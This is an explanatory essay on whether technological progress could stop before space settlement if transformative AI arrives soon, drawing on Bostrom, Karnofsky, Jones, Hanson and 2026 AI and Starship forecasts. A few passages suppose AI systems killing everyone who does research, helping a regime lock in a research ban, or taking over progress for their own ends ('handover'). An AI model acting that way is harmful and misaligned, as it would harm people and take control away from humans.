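# Could technological progress stop before space settlement or further discoveries if transformative AI comes soon?

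## What would it mean for technological progress to stop?

Technological progress is the accumulation of knowledge that lets people do what they could not do before. For most of history it was too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Since the industrial revolution it has been fast enough for people to plan around, and hopes for the coming century include cities on Mars, probes to other stars, treatments for ageing and answers to open questions in physics. Many forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most research and most work to arrive before any of these. If they are right, these advances might come early, come without much human involvement, or never come at all. People can easily confuse these outcomes when they talk about progress "stopping", but an argument for one is not an argument for the others.

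### Transformative AI and superintelligence

The term *transformative AI* describes AI by its effect on the world, whatever its internal workings. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines it as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. That definition leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed test. AI would probably qualify if it could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that went on to drive such a transition. It would also qualify if it could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, at roughly the cost of human employees. And it would qualify if an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drove the transition itself. Automated research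 and work matter most for the future of invention, so "transformative AI" below means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, chiefly by automating most research and most other work.

Some economists define transformative AI more strictly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reserves the term for AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, and notes that this transformation has not yet happened.

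*Superintelligence* is a stronger notion, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) put rough numbers on it in *From AGI to ASI*. Their superintelligence reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finishes perhaps ten times sooner. They limit the experts to 2010 technology, because experts with newer tools might first build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

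AI could be transformative without being superintelligent. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, which speeds up science enormously, but is poor at much else. Such a system might lead to a Mars city decades earlier without being able to take over the project from people. Superintelligence wouldn't guarantee any particular invention either. Genewein and colleagues warn that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing, upload human brains or build Dyson spheres, structures around a star that capture much of its light.

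### The technology tree and technological maturity

The usual picture of how inventions depend on one another is the *technology tree* from strategy games, in which a player can reach a technology only after reaching those it depends on. "Tree" is slightly wrong, since branches of technology can rejoin. A Mars city, for example, would need heavy rockets, sealed farms and a compact power source, which come from quite different lines of work. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes an attempt to chart all the major inventions in history on a timeline, with the connections between them. One of its stories links the revolver to the movie camera.

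AI depends on chips, data and algorithms, and on nothing that a Mars city would contribute. That is why it can come first.

People disagree about how far the technology tree fixes the order of inventions. *The future of AI is already written*, an essay from Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, claims that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose now. One can reject that and still think that every route up the tree leads to the same final set of abilities. This end point is called *technological maturity*, the state in which nearly all the important capabilities that physics allows have become available. If progress stopped at maturity, it would be because it had finished, so the worrying kind of stop is one that comes earlier.

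### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) turned the idea of a fixed end into an explicit claim, which he named the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic ..." will become available.

A basic capability is best read as a general power, such as keeping people alive on another planet, rather than a particular machine. "Possible" means consistent with physical law and material constraints. "Effectively" covers the case in which serious research has ended but a few hobbyists carry on. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, gives a popular paraphrase that omits "important" and "basic" and refers to all technological capabilities that physics allows.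 That version is much easier to refute, because a single trivial capability that nobody ever develops would disprove it.

Bostrom argues that the path of research matters less than it seems to. He compares the space of possible capabilities to a large box of finite volume, and research effort to sand poured into it. How someone pours the sand determines where it piles up first, but if they keep pouring, the box fills. Similarly, researchers eventually reach a neglected capability, either by a roundabout route or because better instruments and deeper understanding have made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

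Bostrom did not present the conjecture as a certainty. It would be false if some physically possible capability were too hard to develop even with indefinite effort, or if a capability were within reach but nobody ever developed it although research continued. The sand picture is weakest on the second possibility, since even a tiny effort needs somebody who wants to make it, and a civilisation with narrow interests might never pursue some capabilities. Bostrom allowed that someone could accept the general idea and still look for exceptions.

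Suppose the conjecture is true and AI arrives before the Mars city is built. As long as research continues, AI's early arrival changes only which capabilities are developed first, and the world will still become able to build the city if that is possible at all. If no effort could ever have made it possible, the date of AI's arrival makes no difference. For anyone who accepts the conjecture, then, the question is whether AI could make development efforts effectively cease before all obtainable capabilities have been developed.

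Technological progress might stop in several ways. AI might destroy everyone who does research, itself included, or help a regime ban research and enforce the ban indefinitely, which is one form of *lock-in*. Progress could also bring about its own end. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers the possibility that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has changed how it governs itself. If so, an advance to that level could be the last, no matter who made it.

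The conjecture concerns only whether capabilities are obtained, and Bostrom points out that people may obtain a capability and never use it. The wording also doesn't require humans to be the ones who obtain capabilities.

### Which of the four futures count as a stop

Bostrom sorts humanity's long-run possibilities into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and a posthuman condition. These do not correspond neatly to whether technology advances.

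Humans could go extinct by dying out without a successor, which would end research. They could also go extinct by changing into something that no longer counts as *Homo sapiens*, in which case research could continue. Advanced AI adds the possibility that people die out but machines keep working. Technological progress would then stop only if the machines did no research.

In recurrent collapse, a global civilisation falls and recovers repeatedly, without end. Every collapse on record has been local, and other societies carried on. A permanent cycle would keep technology below a ceiling, but Bostrom thinks its cause would have to be finely balanced, strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to kill off the species. Even a small, constant chance of escape or extinction in each round would probably end the cycle eventually. If that chance were 5 per cent, the probability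 of the cycle lasting a hundred rounds would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. The cycle could go on forever only if the chance of leaving it shrank towards zero quickly enough. Recurrent collapse is therefore better understood as a delay of unknown length before one of the other futures.

A *plateau* is a lasting level at which technology stops improving. Bostrom describes one not radically far above the present level, with people still living recognisably human lives. This is the clearest case of a stop, because research ends even though researchers survive. He finds it unlikely. Physics does not seem to impose a limit so low. Difficulty alone would only slow progress, provided that the work can be divided into feasible steps. A decision to halt would have to cover every country and hold for tens of thousands of years. "Plateau" can also mean the levelling-off after technological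 maturity, when nothing important remains to be discovered.

Bostrom calls a condition posthuman if it has at least one of several drastic features, such as a population above a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years. A civilisation might reach this condition gradually, or abruptly through an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve their successors and capability grows very fast. In both cases technological progress would continue, though humans might decide very little.

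### One Mars city, three outcomes

Some people hope to see a city on Mars this century, with a hundred thousand residents and its own farms and foundries. If transformative AI comes first, at least three things could happen to that city.

A city on Mars might never be built because of *truncation*, which means that no one, human or machine, ever reaches part of the technology tree. This could happen if a catastrophe killed everyone and left no working AI, or if a permanent ban stopped research before anyone learned how to sustain a town on Mars. If engineers knew how to build the city but everyone preferred to stay on Earth, Mars would still be empty, but this would not be truncation, because the capability would exist and that branch of the tree would be complete.

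*Handover* means that progress continues, but AI systems direct it instead of people. For example, machines could land on Mars, mine it, and build factories and computing halls for their own ends. From a distance, the result might look like the city people had hoped for, but for someone who wanted to live there, it could be as complete a loss as truncation. Handover is not a counterexample to the completion conjecture, however, and measured technological output would continue without interruption.

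With *overtaking*, AI arrives before the planned city on Mars and changes how, when or whether it is built, but the world doesn't lose any abilities. AI systems might design the engines, radiation shelters and sealed farms, so that the first residents move in decades earlier than they would have with human engineers alone. Robots might build the whole city before people arrive. Or AI might provide something people want more than Mars, and they lose interest in the plan.

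Most scenarios can be classified by whether the capability ever comes to exist and whether people direct the work. These questions are independent enough for the outcomes to overlap. For example, *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay on the EA Forum, predicts both overtaking and handover: superintelligent AI would bring Dyson spheres and interstellar probes, and it would replace human labour and judgement as well as speeding up growth. The essay treats only two futures as plausible, one in which AI progress slows down and one in which the world becomes radically strange. This dichotomy depends on space technology being feasible given enough intelligence.

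*Super human AI is a very low hanging fruit* disputes that. It argues from biology that superhuman AI is comparatively easy, but describes space colonisation, brain emulation and radical life extension as plausibly impossible in the form people usually imagine. If that form of space colonisation is impossible, the Mars city is never built in any scenario, and it would be a mistake to blame AI for its absence.

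### Four levels of achievement in space

"Reaching space" covers projects that differ enormously in difficulty and in whether they need people at all.

| Level | What counts as reaching it | Are people necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Human landing | People set foot on another world, as on the Moon | Yes |
| Self-sustaining settlement | A community that would survive if ships from Earth stopped coming | Yes |
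| Solar-system industry | Mines, factories and power collection beyond Earth, up to a *Dyson swarm*, a very large set of solar collectors around the Sun | No |
| Interstellar expansion | Settlers or machines reach other stars and build there | No |

*Large-scale settlement* begins at the second level. It means self-sustaining communities or industry beyond Earth, as opposed to visits and outposts.

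Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Eugene Cernan and Harrison Schmitt left the Moon on 14 December 1972, and half a century later nobody lived there. *A Medium Scenario*, a piece of fiction about the near future, opens with their departure and makes them the last people ever to walk on another world. Apollo's rockets were good enough for a landing, but the program provided neither a reason to stay nor a way to live without supplies from Earth, and a settlement would have needed both.

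Failing at one level does not rule out reaching later ones either, because machines can skip the levels that need people. A civilisation of machines could reach other stars without any human having landed on Mars. Bostrom, in a shorter article also titled *The Future of Humanity*, expected space colonisation to become economical with machine intelligence and advanced nanotechnology. He described a *self-replicating probe*, a spacecraft that travels to a planet, builds a manufacturing base from local material and launches copies of itself towards other stars. The result might be a sphere of technology that spreads from Earth at a significant fraction of the speed of light. Such a probe needs no air, food or return trip, and Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI is much simpler to suspend for a long voyage than a living creature.

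## Could progress run out before people settle space, even without transformative AI?

If AI arrives first and nobody ever settles space, people might have failed to do so even without AI. Several economists expect progress to slow for reasons unrelated to AI, and in one model it stops permanently at less than twice today's level.

Most of this work measures economic growth, because technological progress has no agreed unit. Growth is an imperfect substitute, since it could also level off at technological maturity, which wouldn't prevent people from settling Mars.

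### Why 2 per cent growth cannot last

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky considers an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year, roughly the recent rate in the richest countries, and so doubles every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 (1.02^8,200) times its present size. The Milky Way probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms; Karnofsky's high-end estimate, which treats the galaxy's whole mass as hydrogen, is 5.4 × 10^69. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's. Nobody could fetch more matter from outside the galaxy in that time, since even light would travel only 8,200 light-years.

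Karnofsky adapted the argument from the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Limits to growth* (2009) concludes that present growth rates cannot physically last another ten thousand years. Growth at these rates would use up the available energy before the available atoms. If energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, it rises tenfold each century, matching the output of the Sun within 1,400 years and that of all the stars in the galaxy combined within 2,500.

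Some readers replied that growth doesn't need more matter, because people could keep finding better uses for the same atoms. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky tries to be as generous to this idea as possible. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that for every atom in the galaxy, one person lives a year made up of such seconds. Growth of 2 per cent would reach this total in about 9,000 years, and would then have to continue beyond it. (Karnofsky's figure for the number of seconds in a year is ten times too high, but correcting it moves the date by only about a century.) He grants that this doesn't prove such growth impossible, but argues that a trend only a couple of hundred years old gives little reason to expect anything so strange.

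Another common reaction was "call me in a few thousand years". Karnofsky answers in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that ten thousand years is short beside the billions that civilisation might have ahead of it. That is fair, but the reaction has some merit for space settlement, because even one more millennium of ordinary growth would leave plenty of time to build on Mars. The calculation, which assumes that the economy can already use the whole galaxy, shows that steady growth must end but not that it will end early.

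Karnofsky sees three ways growth could end: it could fade into stagnation, collapse in a catastrophe, or accelerate until it hits the limits. He doesn't consider stagnation the most likely. But the acceleration he describes depends on multiplying the minds at work, through advanced AI or digital copies of people. Without those, stagnation and collapse become much more likely.

### Three views about settling the galaxy

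In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky says he thinks there is a good chance of an explosion in productivity by 2100, which could soon lead to spacecraft that build lasting settlements around other stars. He admits that this sounds wild, because it would place people alive today at the very start of the period in which humanity, or some descendant of it, spreads through the galaxy. That period could be short compared with the universe's age of nearly 14 billion years, since a civilisation could fill the galaxy in about 1.4 billion years even at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft.

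In what Karnofsky calls the "conservative" view, the galaxy still fills up, but later. Expansion might take another 500 years if AI disappoints, or 100,000 years if progress stagnates and civilisations fall and rise many times. Karnofsky considers this view just as wild, because either delay would be less than one pixel wide on a timeline of the galaxy. People alive today would still be among the tiny fraction who lived just before the galaxy filled up.

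The "skeptical" view is that humans will never expand into space. Settling other planets might be impossible in practice, people might not want to do it, humanity might destroy itself first, or aliens might get in the way. Karnofsky gives these possibilities a combined probability of more than 50 per cent, but he finds near-certainty wild because it would take extraordinary confidence about the limits of technology or about what people will choose over many thousands of years. He doesn't treat the galaxy's apparent emptiness as decisive either. He thinks intelligent life is probably very rare, in which case humanity may already have passed the hardest steps. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would make him more pessimistic, because whatever stopped that life from spreading would probably stop humans too.

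"Wild" here describes how special a view makes the present look, not how improbable the view is. The more useful part of the argument is the 100,000-year scenario, in which even long stagnation is only a delay. This is true only if enough people are around to resume research after every bad period.

### The idea-production equation

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has worked out when research fades and when it stops. His starting point is that growth comes from ideas, which any number of people can use at once. A firm that builds a second car factory has to buy new machines, but it can reuse the blueprints. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses an equation for the production of ideas that can be written as follows:

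dA/dt = α × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the stock of knowledge, dA/dt is the amount added each year, L is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers helps. If it is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much, and if it is lower, they produce less than twice as much because they get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, α × L^λ / A^β. When β is above zero, growth slows as knowledge accumulates, unless the number of researchers rises fast enough to compensate.

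In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate that β is about 3 if λ is 1. With those values, maintaining the same growth rate takes eight times as many researchers each time knowledge doubles.

Suppose first that L stays constant. If g is the growth rate at the start, the solution is

A = A₀ × (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

The bracket grows without limit, so knowledge does too. If growth starts at 1 per cent a year, knowledge doubles after about 230 years, doubles again after another 1,900, and doubles a third time after another 15,000. Eventually, growth would be too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime.

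Now suppose that L shrinks by a constant percentage η (eta) every year. Each year's research then adds less than the last, and all the future additions together come to a finite amount. Knowledge approaches a ceiling:

A* = A₀ × (1 + β × g / (λ × η))^(1/β)

If β is 3, λ is 1, and g and η are both 1 per cent, the ceiling is about 1.59 times today's knowledge (the cube root of 4). A workforce that shrinks by 1 per cent a year will only ever do as much research as today's workforce would do in 100 years if it stayed the same size.

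| Years from now | Knowledge if the number of researchers stays constant (today = 1) | Knowledge if it falls by 1 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| 500 | 2.52 | 1.58 |
| 1,000 | 3.14 | 1.59 |
| 10,000 | 6.70 | 1.59 |

Suppose, for illustration, that a self-sustaining Mars city needs twice today's knowledge. A constant research workforce would reach that level in about 230 years, but the shrinking one never would, so progress would stop before settlement even without a disaster or ban. Nobody knows how much knowledge the city would need, and A is an average over the whole economy. A small population could put most of its researchers on rockets and sealed farms and get further in those fields than the average suggests.

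### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues calculated research productivity by dividing productivity growth by the number of researchers. If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports their figures but disputes what they mean. Chip density rose by about 35 per cent a year for decades. From the research spending of dozens of semiconductor firms, Bloom and colleagues calculated that the effective number of researchers working on this grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year. The pattern is similar in farming, where yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1969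 and 2009, while research on them grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the American economy, research effort has increased 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

One objection is that this method doesn't measure ideas directly. Asterisk gives the example of plant breeders who develop better seeds every year, but farmers don't buy them, perhaps because trying a new seed is risky. Yields would stagnate, and the method would wrongly attribute that to the breeders.

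In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) therefore counted patents instead. Using all patenting by American firms over 45 years, they found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had increased. Patents were still associated with faster productivity growth, about as strongly as before, but the growth that firms achieved apart from their patents had declined. Asterisk reports that in a 2025 version of the study, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by about 50 per cent since 1977, though the data were too noisy to be sure that it had risen at all.

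A firm can split one idea into several patents. The 2025 version partly deals with this by counting breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Firms produced three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977. Asterisk concludes that markets have become worse at rewarding good technology, since less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones.

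If Asterisk is right, better competition policy might reverse the slowdown, and β is lower than Bloom and colleagues' estimate. Either way, I expect the problem would affect a Mars programme less, at least if a government paid for it.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an earlier draft of the study, questions the use of constant exponential growth as the benchmark. If researchers raised a crop's yield by the same number of tonnes every year, its percentage growth would fall, and the study's method would show a decline in research productivity. For someone waiting for a particular invention, the level of knowledge matters more than its growth rate. With a constant number of researchers, that level keeps rising whatever the value of β.

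*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that people also get better at finding them, with more researchers and better methods. Over most of history, this improvement outpaced the rising difficulty, and growth accelerated. But part of the improvement came from population growth, which may not continue.

### What a shrinking population would do

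A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to stay constant. Jones cites United Nations figures from 2019 of 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China, 1.4 for Japan and 1.3 for Italy and Spain. Conventional forecasts predict that the world's population will level off at eight to ten billion, but nothing about family life would make birth rates settle at two children per woman. Jones therefore asks what would happen if the population kept falling.

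Jones's model treats everyone as a potential source of ideas, so L is the whole population. He assumes that productivity initially grows by 1 per cent a year and that the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year. With the estimates from Bloom and colleagues, average income then levels off only 60 to 90 per cent above its present level. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, in which living standards stagnate "for a population that gradually vanishes". He reports that knowledge would get halfway to its ceiling in 85 to 133 years, but his formula gives those figures for a population that shrinks by half a per cent a year. At the 1 per cent he assumes, it gives about 50 to 75 years.

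A shrinking population would put a ceiling on income even if ideas weren't getting harder to find. Older growth models assume they aren't, so a constant population produces exponential growth forever. When Jones lets the population shrink in such a model, growth still stops, at an income 170 per cent above the present one. The Empty Planet would therefore remain possible even if Fort and colleagues were completely right about patents. Having more people do research wouldn't remove the ceiling either, because the share of the population doing research can't rise above 100 per cent.

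Better policy might not be enough if it comes late. Parents don't consider how their children's ideas might benefit the rest of the world, so they may have fewer children than would be best for everyone. In Jones's model, a society that corrects this early enough can return to growth in both population and income. If it waits too long, even the best policy from then on leads to the Empty Planet. The model also assumes that knowledge is never lost. If knowledge decayed at a steady rate, living standards would eventually fall. Something like this may have happened in Tasmania, where a small population lost technology over thousands of years. But Michael Kremer, the economist Jones cites on the case, doubted that such losses matter much for the world as a whole.

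Jones stresses that his results are "not a forecast". AI could supply the missing ideas, medicine could cut mortality enough for the population to grow despite low fertility, or groups that have many children could eventually outnumber everyone else. He mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, which has had more than seven children per woman in recent decades.

I think high-fertility groups are the best reason to doubt a permanent stop. A population of eight billion that shrinks by 1 per cent a year takes about 900 years to fall below one million. If a community of one million grew by 1 per cent a year while everyone else shrank at that rate, it would outnumber the rest after about 450 years. Its descendants would have to keep having large families throughout, which is far from certain. But if they did, the Empty Planet would be a pause of several centuries.

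*Ultimate Resource Peaking*, a calmer paper from the Center for Global Development, predicts that growth in living standards will eventually decline as the supply of potential innovators shrinks. It suggests that less discrimination and more focus on innovation could postpone this. It also notes that ten billion people living sustainably at a slowly advancing frontier would be better off than their ancestors ever imagined. That is true, but such a world could still lack the means or desire to settle Mars.

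### Hanson on the exhaustion of innovation

Hanson has argued for two limits on innovation. One is that useful ideas will eventually run out. In a passage quoted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he accepts that the number of possible designs is effectively infinite, but expects the search for physically useful ones to reach "greatly diminishing returns". Improvements would then come astronomically more slowly. Progress in art and entertainment would slow a little later, because creatures like humans can gain only so much from ever more detailed virtual worlds. He expects the slowdown within a million years, which is brief compared with the age of the Earth, so nearly all innovation would fall within a short stretch of history.

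Crawford, in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, replies that people have always found new areas of innovation as old ones slowed down. This is a good answer to the claim that ideas are running out now. It doesn't rule out a limit that might be hundreds of thousands of years away, but a limit that distant wouldn't prevent people from building a city on Mars.

Hanson's other argument, in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* on the blog Overcoming Bias, concerns this century. He assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, and he expects population to peak in about thirty years and the economy to shrink with it. Innovation would then "grind to a halt" until well after fertility recovered, perhaps many centuries later.

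To measure how much innovation remains, he compares two economies of equal size. One doubles every D years, while the other halves every H years. The shrinking economy produces only a finite amount over the whole of the future, and the growing one produces the same amount in

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D) years

Hanson sets D at 23.9 years, the average since 1980. If women have 1.48 children on average and a generation lasts 30 years, the population halves every 60 years and T is about 43. Adding the 30 years before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the recent pace. A fertility rate of 1.68 gives 92 years' worth, and 1.05 gives 58. Hanson concludes that the world should expect at most another century's worth of innovation before the pause, unless human-level AI arrives first and makes up for the shrinking population.

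One commenter on the post objected that Hanson has cause and effect the wrong way round. Historically, innovation allowed population to grow, and with much better institutions a world with a tenth of today's population might innovate more than the present one. This seems to me the best reply, because the rest of Hanson's argument depends on his view of cause and effect. Hanson partly anticipated it, noting that governments and firms have long tried to promote innovation without much success. Even if he is right, innovation would pause, and people could resume work on a Mars city afterwards if they had kept the knowledge they needed.

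### Has growth already peaked?

The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that the fastest growth in history may already be over. In *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, he notes that the world economy grew by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1960s but only about 3 per cent in the 2010s. It doubled roughly three times over that period, and earlier in history three doublings had always brought a clear increase in the growth rate, such as the three between 600 BC and 1715 that led up to the Industrial Revolution. Vinding adds that some great advances can happen only once. Messages already cross the Earth at the speed of light, so nobody can repeat the jump from the horse to the telegraph. He considers each of these points weak evidence alone, but gives them more weight together.

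A commenter replied that much of the decline in global growth comes from slower population growth. Total output can grow more slowly for this reason even if technology improves as fast as ever. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* reports that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown much more steadily, at about 2 per cent a year since 1900, though recent data suggest that this growth may be slowing too. David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, responds to the general idea of a peak by pointing out that past slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, though he doesn't claim to know whether this one will.

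Even if the growth rate has peaked, much more progress may be to come. After three doublings the economy is eight times as large, so growth of 3 per cent now adds more than four times as much output each year as growth of 5.5 per cent did before those doublings. Vinding doesn't think slow growth would keep civilisation on Earth. He estimates that if civilisation eventually expands at close to the speed of light, growth of about 3 per cent a year would delay the start of that expansion by a few hundred years, or at most a few thousand, compared with the fastest growth physics allows.

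### Stagnation as a route to never settling space

Slow growth alone would probably only delay a Mars city. Population decline is more dangerous because it limits the total research people will ever do and would make the city harder to pay for. The first self-sustaining settlement will cost roughly the same however many people pay for it, but a shrinking population would have fewer taxpayers every decade and more empty land at home. If the decline never reversed, people could stay comfortable for centuries and still die out without settling another world.

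Nobody can reliably estimate how likely progress is to run out before people settle space, because that depends on how families will behave hundreds of years from now. But it is plausible enough that we shouldn't assume people would reach Mars without transformative AI. In some futures without it, research ends too early, and a city on Mars would have been possible only with machines that could do research.

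## Will transformative AI arrive before large-scale space settlement?

Machines that can do research will probably exist before anyone lives permanently beyond Earth. It is less certain that they will exist before the first people land on Mars, and astronauts could easily return to the Moon before AI becomes transformative.

### AI forecasts in 2026

As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and AI has solved some famous open problems in mathematics. But people still do most of the world's work, so AI isn't yet transformative.

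Forecasters usually predict when AI will reach a milestone that everyone could recognise. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, about 1,900 people have estimated when the first "general AI system" will appear. In mid-2026 their median date was November 2030, with a 50% chance of a date between March 2028 and October 2036 and a 25% chance of a later one.

A system needs robotic skills as well as intellectual ones to meet the Metaculus definition. *Forecasting AGI*, an analysis of such questions, considers robotics probably the hardest requirement, so AI that can do all purely intellectual work might come earlier. But a system could also meet the definition without transforming the world at once. Metaculus users expect that five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can), the world economy will be growing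 by about 7.4 per cent a year and only about 40 per cent of Americans will have jobs. Those numbers would mean an enormous change, but only about thirty people answered each question.

The median has moved back and forth. It was April 2030 in early 2025, according to a copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and June 2033 that October. A commenter on a post by AI Futures Project (2026) gave Metaculus's AGI median as February 2033 on 4 September 2026, more than two years later than the mid-2026 figure. Swings of about three years matter a great deal for planning AI policy, but less for judging whether transformative AI will arrive before a city on Mars.

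The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, expects faster progress. It tracks a milestone called the automated coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), recorded in July, he gave the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research.

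In August 2026, AI Futures Project used one of its methods to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers. The method assumes that the gain over working unaided grows exponentially. If AI makes engineers twice as fast, this gain is 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that engineers are now twice as fast, that the gain doubles every five months, and that engineers would be 20 times as fast when the automated coder arrives. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

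The present speed-up is uncertain. The research organisation METR measured a speed-up of 4 to 20 per cent, though it thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join the study. Anthropic's employees estimated a fourfold speed-up in an internal survey. This disagreement has a limited effect on the date, since starting from METR's 20 per cent delays the milestone by only about a year. A doubling time of ten months instead of five delays it by nearly two years, to early 2030. The method is most vulnerable to a break in the trend itself, for example if AI companies run short of useful training data.

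The group also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue and from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and got similar dates. Kokotajlo sees this agreement as some reason for confidence. But the same few people guessed the inputs to all three methods, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously leaned towards dates they already believed.

Kokotajlo's colleagues are more cautious. One of them lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent, and by January 2035 from nearly 90 to 80 per cent. Eli Lifland, another colleague, has long expected later dates than Kokotajlo. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that the two men's forecasts had not moved closer together, even though Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks was less than two and a half years away. Lifland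 agreed that this was somewhat concerning. All of these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

Outside the group, opinions vary more. In April 2026, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?*, a market where people mostly bet play money, gave a probability of 29 per cent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* mentions Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Erdil and Lifland disagree partly about how much benchmark scores reveal about real work, so further high scores may not settle their disagreement.

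Expert surveys have a better record than one might expect. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a survey that asked AI experts when machines would reach 32 milestones, and judges that they got the pace about right overall. This is some reason to trust forecasts of milestones as specific as decoding an unknown language. It is weaker evidence for forecasts of when most work will be automated, because nobody has yet been able to check those.

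### Starship and the return to the Moon

Plans for a city on Mars depend heavily on Starship, the giant rocket that Elon Musk's company SpaceX is developing to be fully reusable. AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026) reports that Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, though SpaceX ended the flight early for safety. On the next flight, on 13 November, the spacecraft released 26 satellites, spent most of a day in orbit and flew back to Texas, where mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but it came down in the Gulf of Mexico.

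Catching the spacecraft matters because reuse could make launches much cheaper. But the journalist Andrew Jones (2026) points out in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* that Starship must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can complete Moon or Mars missions. A prediction-market page from March 2026, *Will SpaceX Starship land on Mars before 2029*, lists refuelling in orbit, long flights through deep space, and landing on Mars among them. The year's orbital flights have mainly tested reaching orbit, releasing satellites and returning to Earth.

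Musk's dates for reaching Mars have been unreliable. In 2017 he presented what he called an aspirational plan to land cargo there in 2022 and people in 2024. In September 2024 he expected uncrewed Starships to leave for Mars in two years and people in four. Starship reached orbit within those two years, but none had left for Mars by early December 2026. Greg (2016) posted the question *SpaceX lands people on Mars by 2030* on Metaculus soon after Musk unveiled the rocket, and by November 2025 users gave it a probability of 0.1 per cent.

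In February 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a self-growing city on the Moon. He thought this might take less than ten years, whereas a Mars city would take more than twenty, and he expected to begin the Mars city in five to seven years. One of his reasons was that ships can leave for the Moon about every ten days and arrive in two days, while good opportunities to leave for Mars come about every 26 months and the trip takes about six months. That July he wrote "I will not forget about Mars" (Benzinga, *Elon Musk Won't 'Forget' About Mars*, 2026).

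SpaceX has also tied some of Musk's pay to settlement. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026), citing a share filing from that May, reports that the board has granted him a billion restricted shares. To get them all, he must bring SpaceX's market value to $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. The grant shows what SpaceX wants to be seen as aiming for, but it isn't a forecast because it has no deadline. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s proposed pay package in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, notes that estimates of the Mars timeline range from several decades to never. She cites the astrophysicist Paul Sutter, who compared Musk's schedule to planning a camping trip without having bought any supplies.

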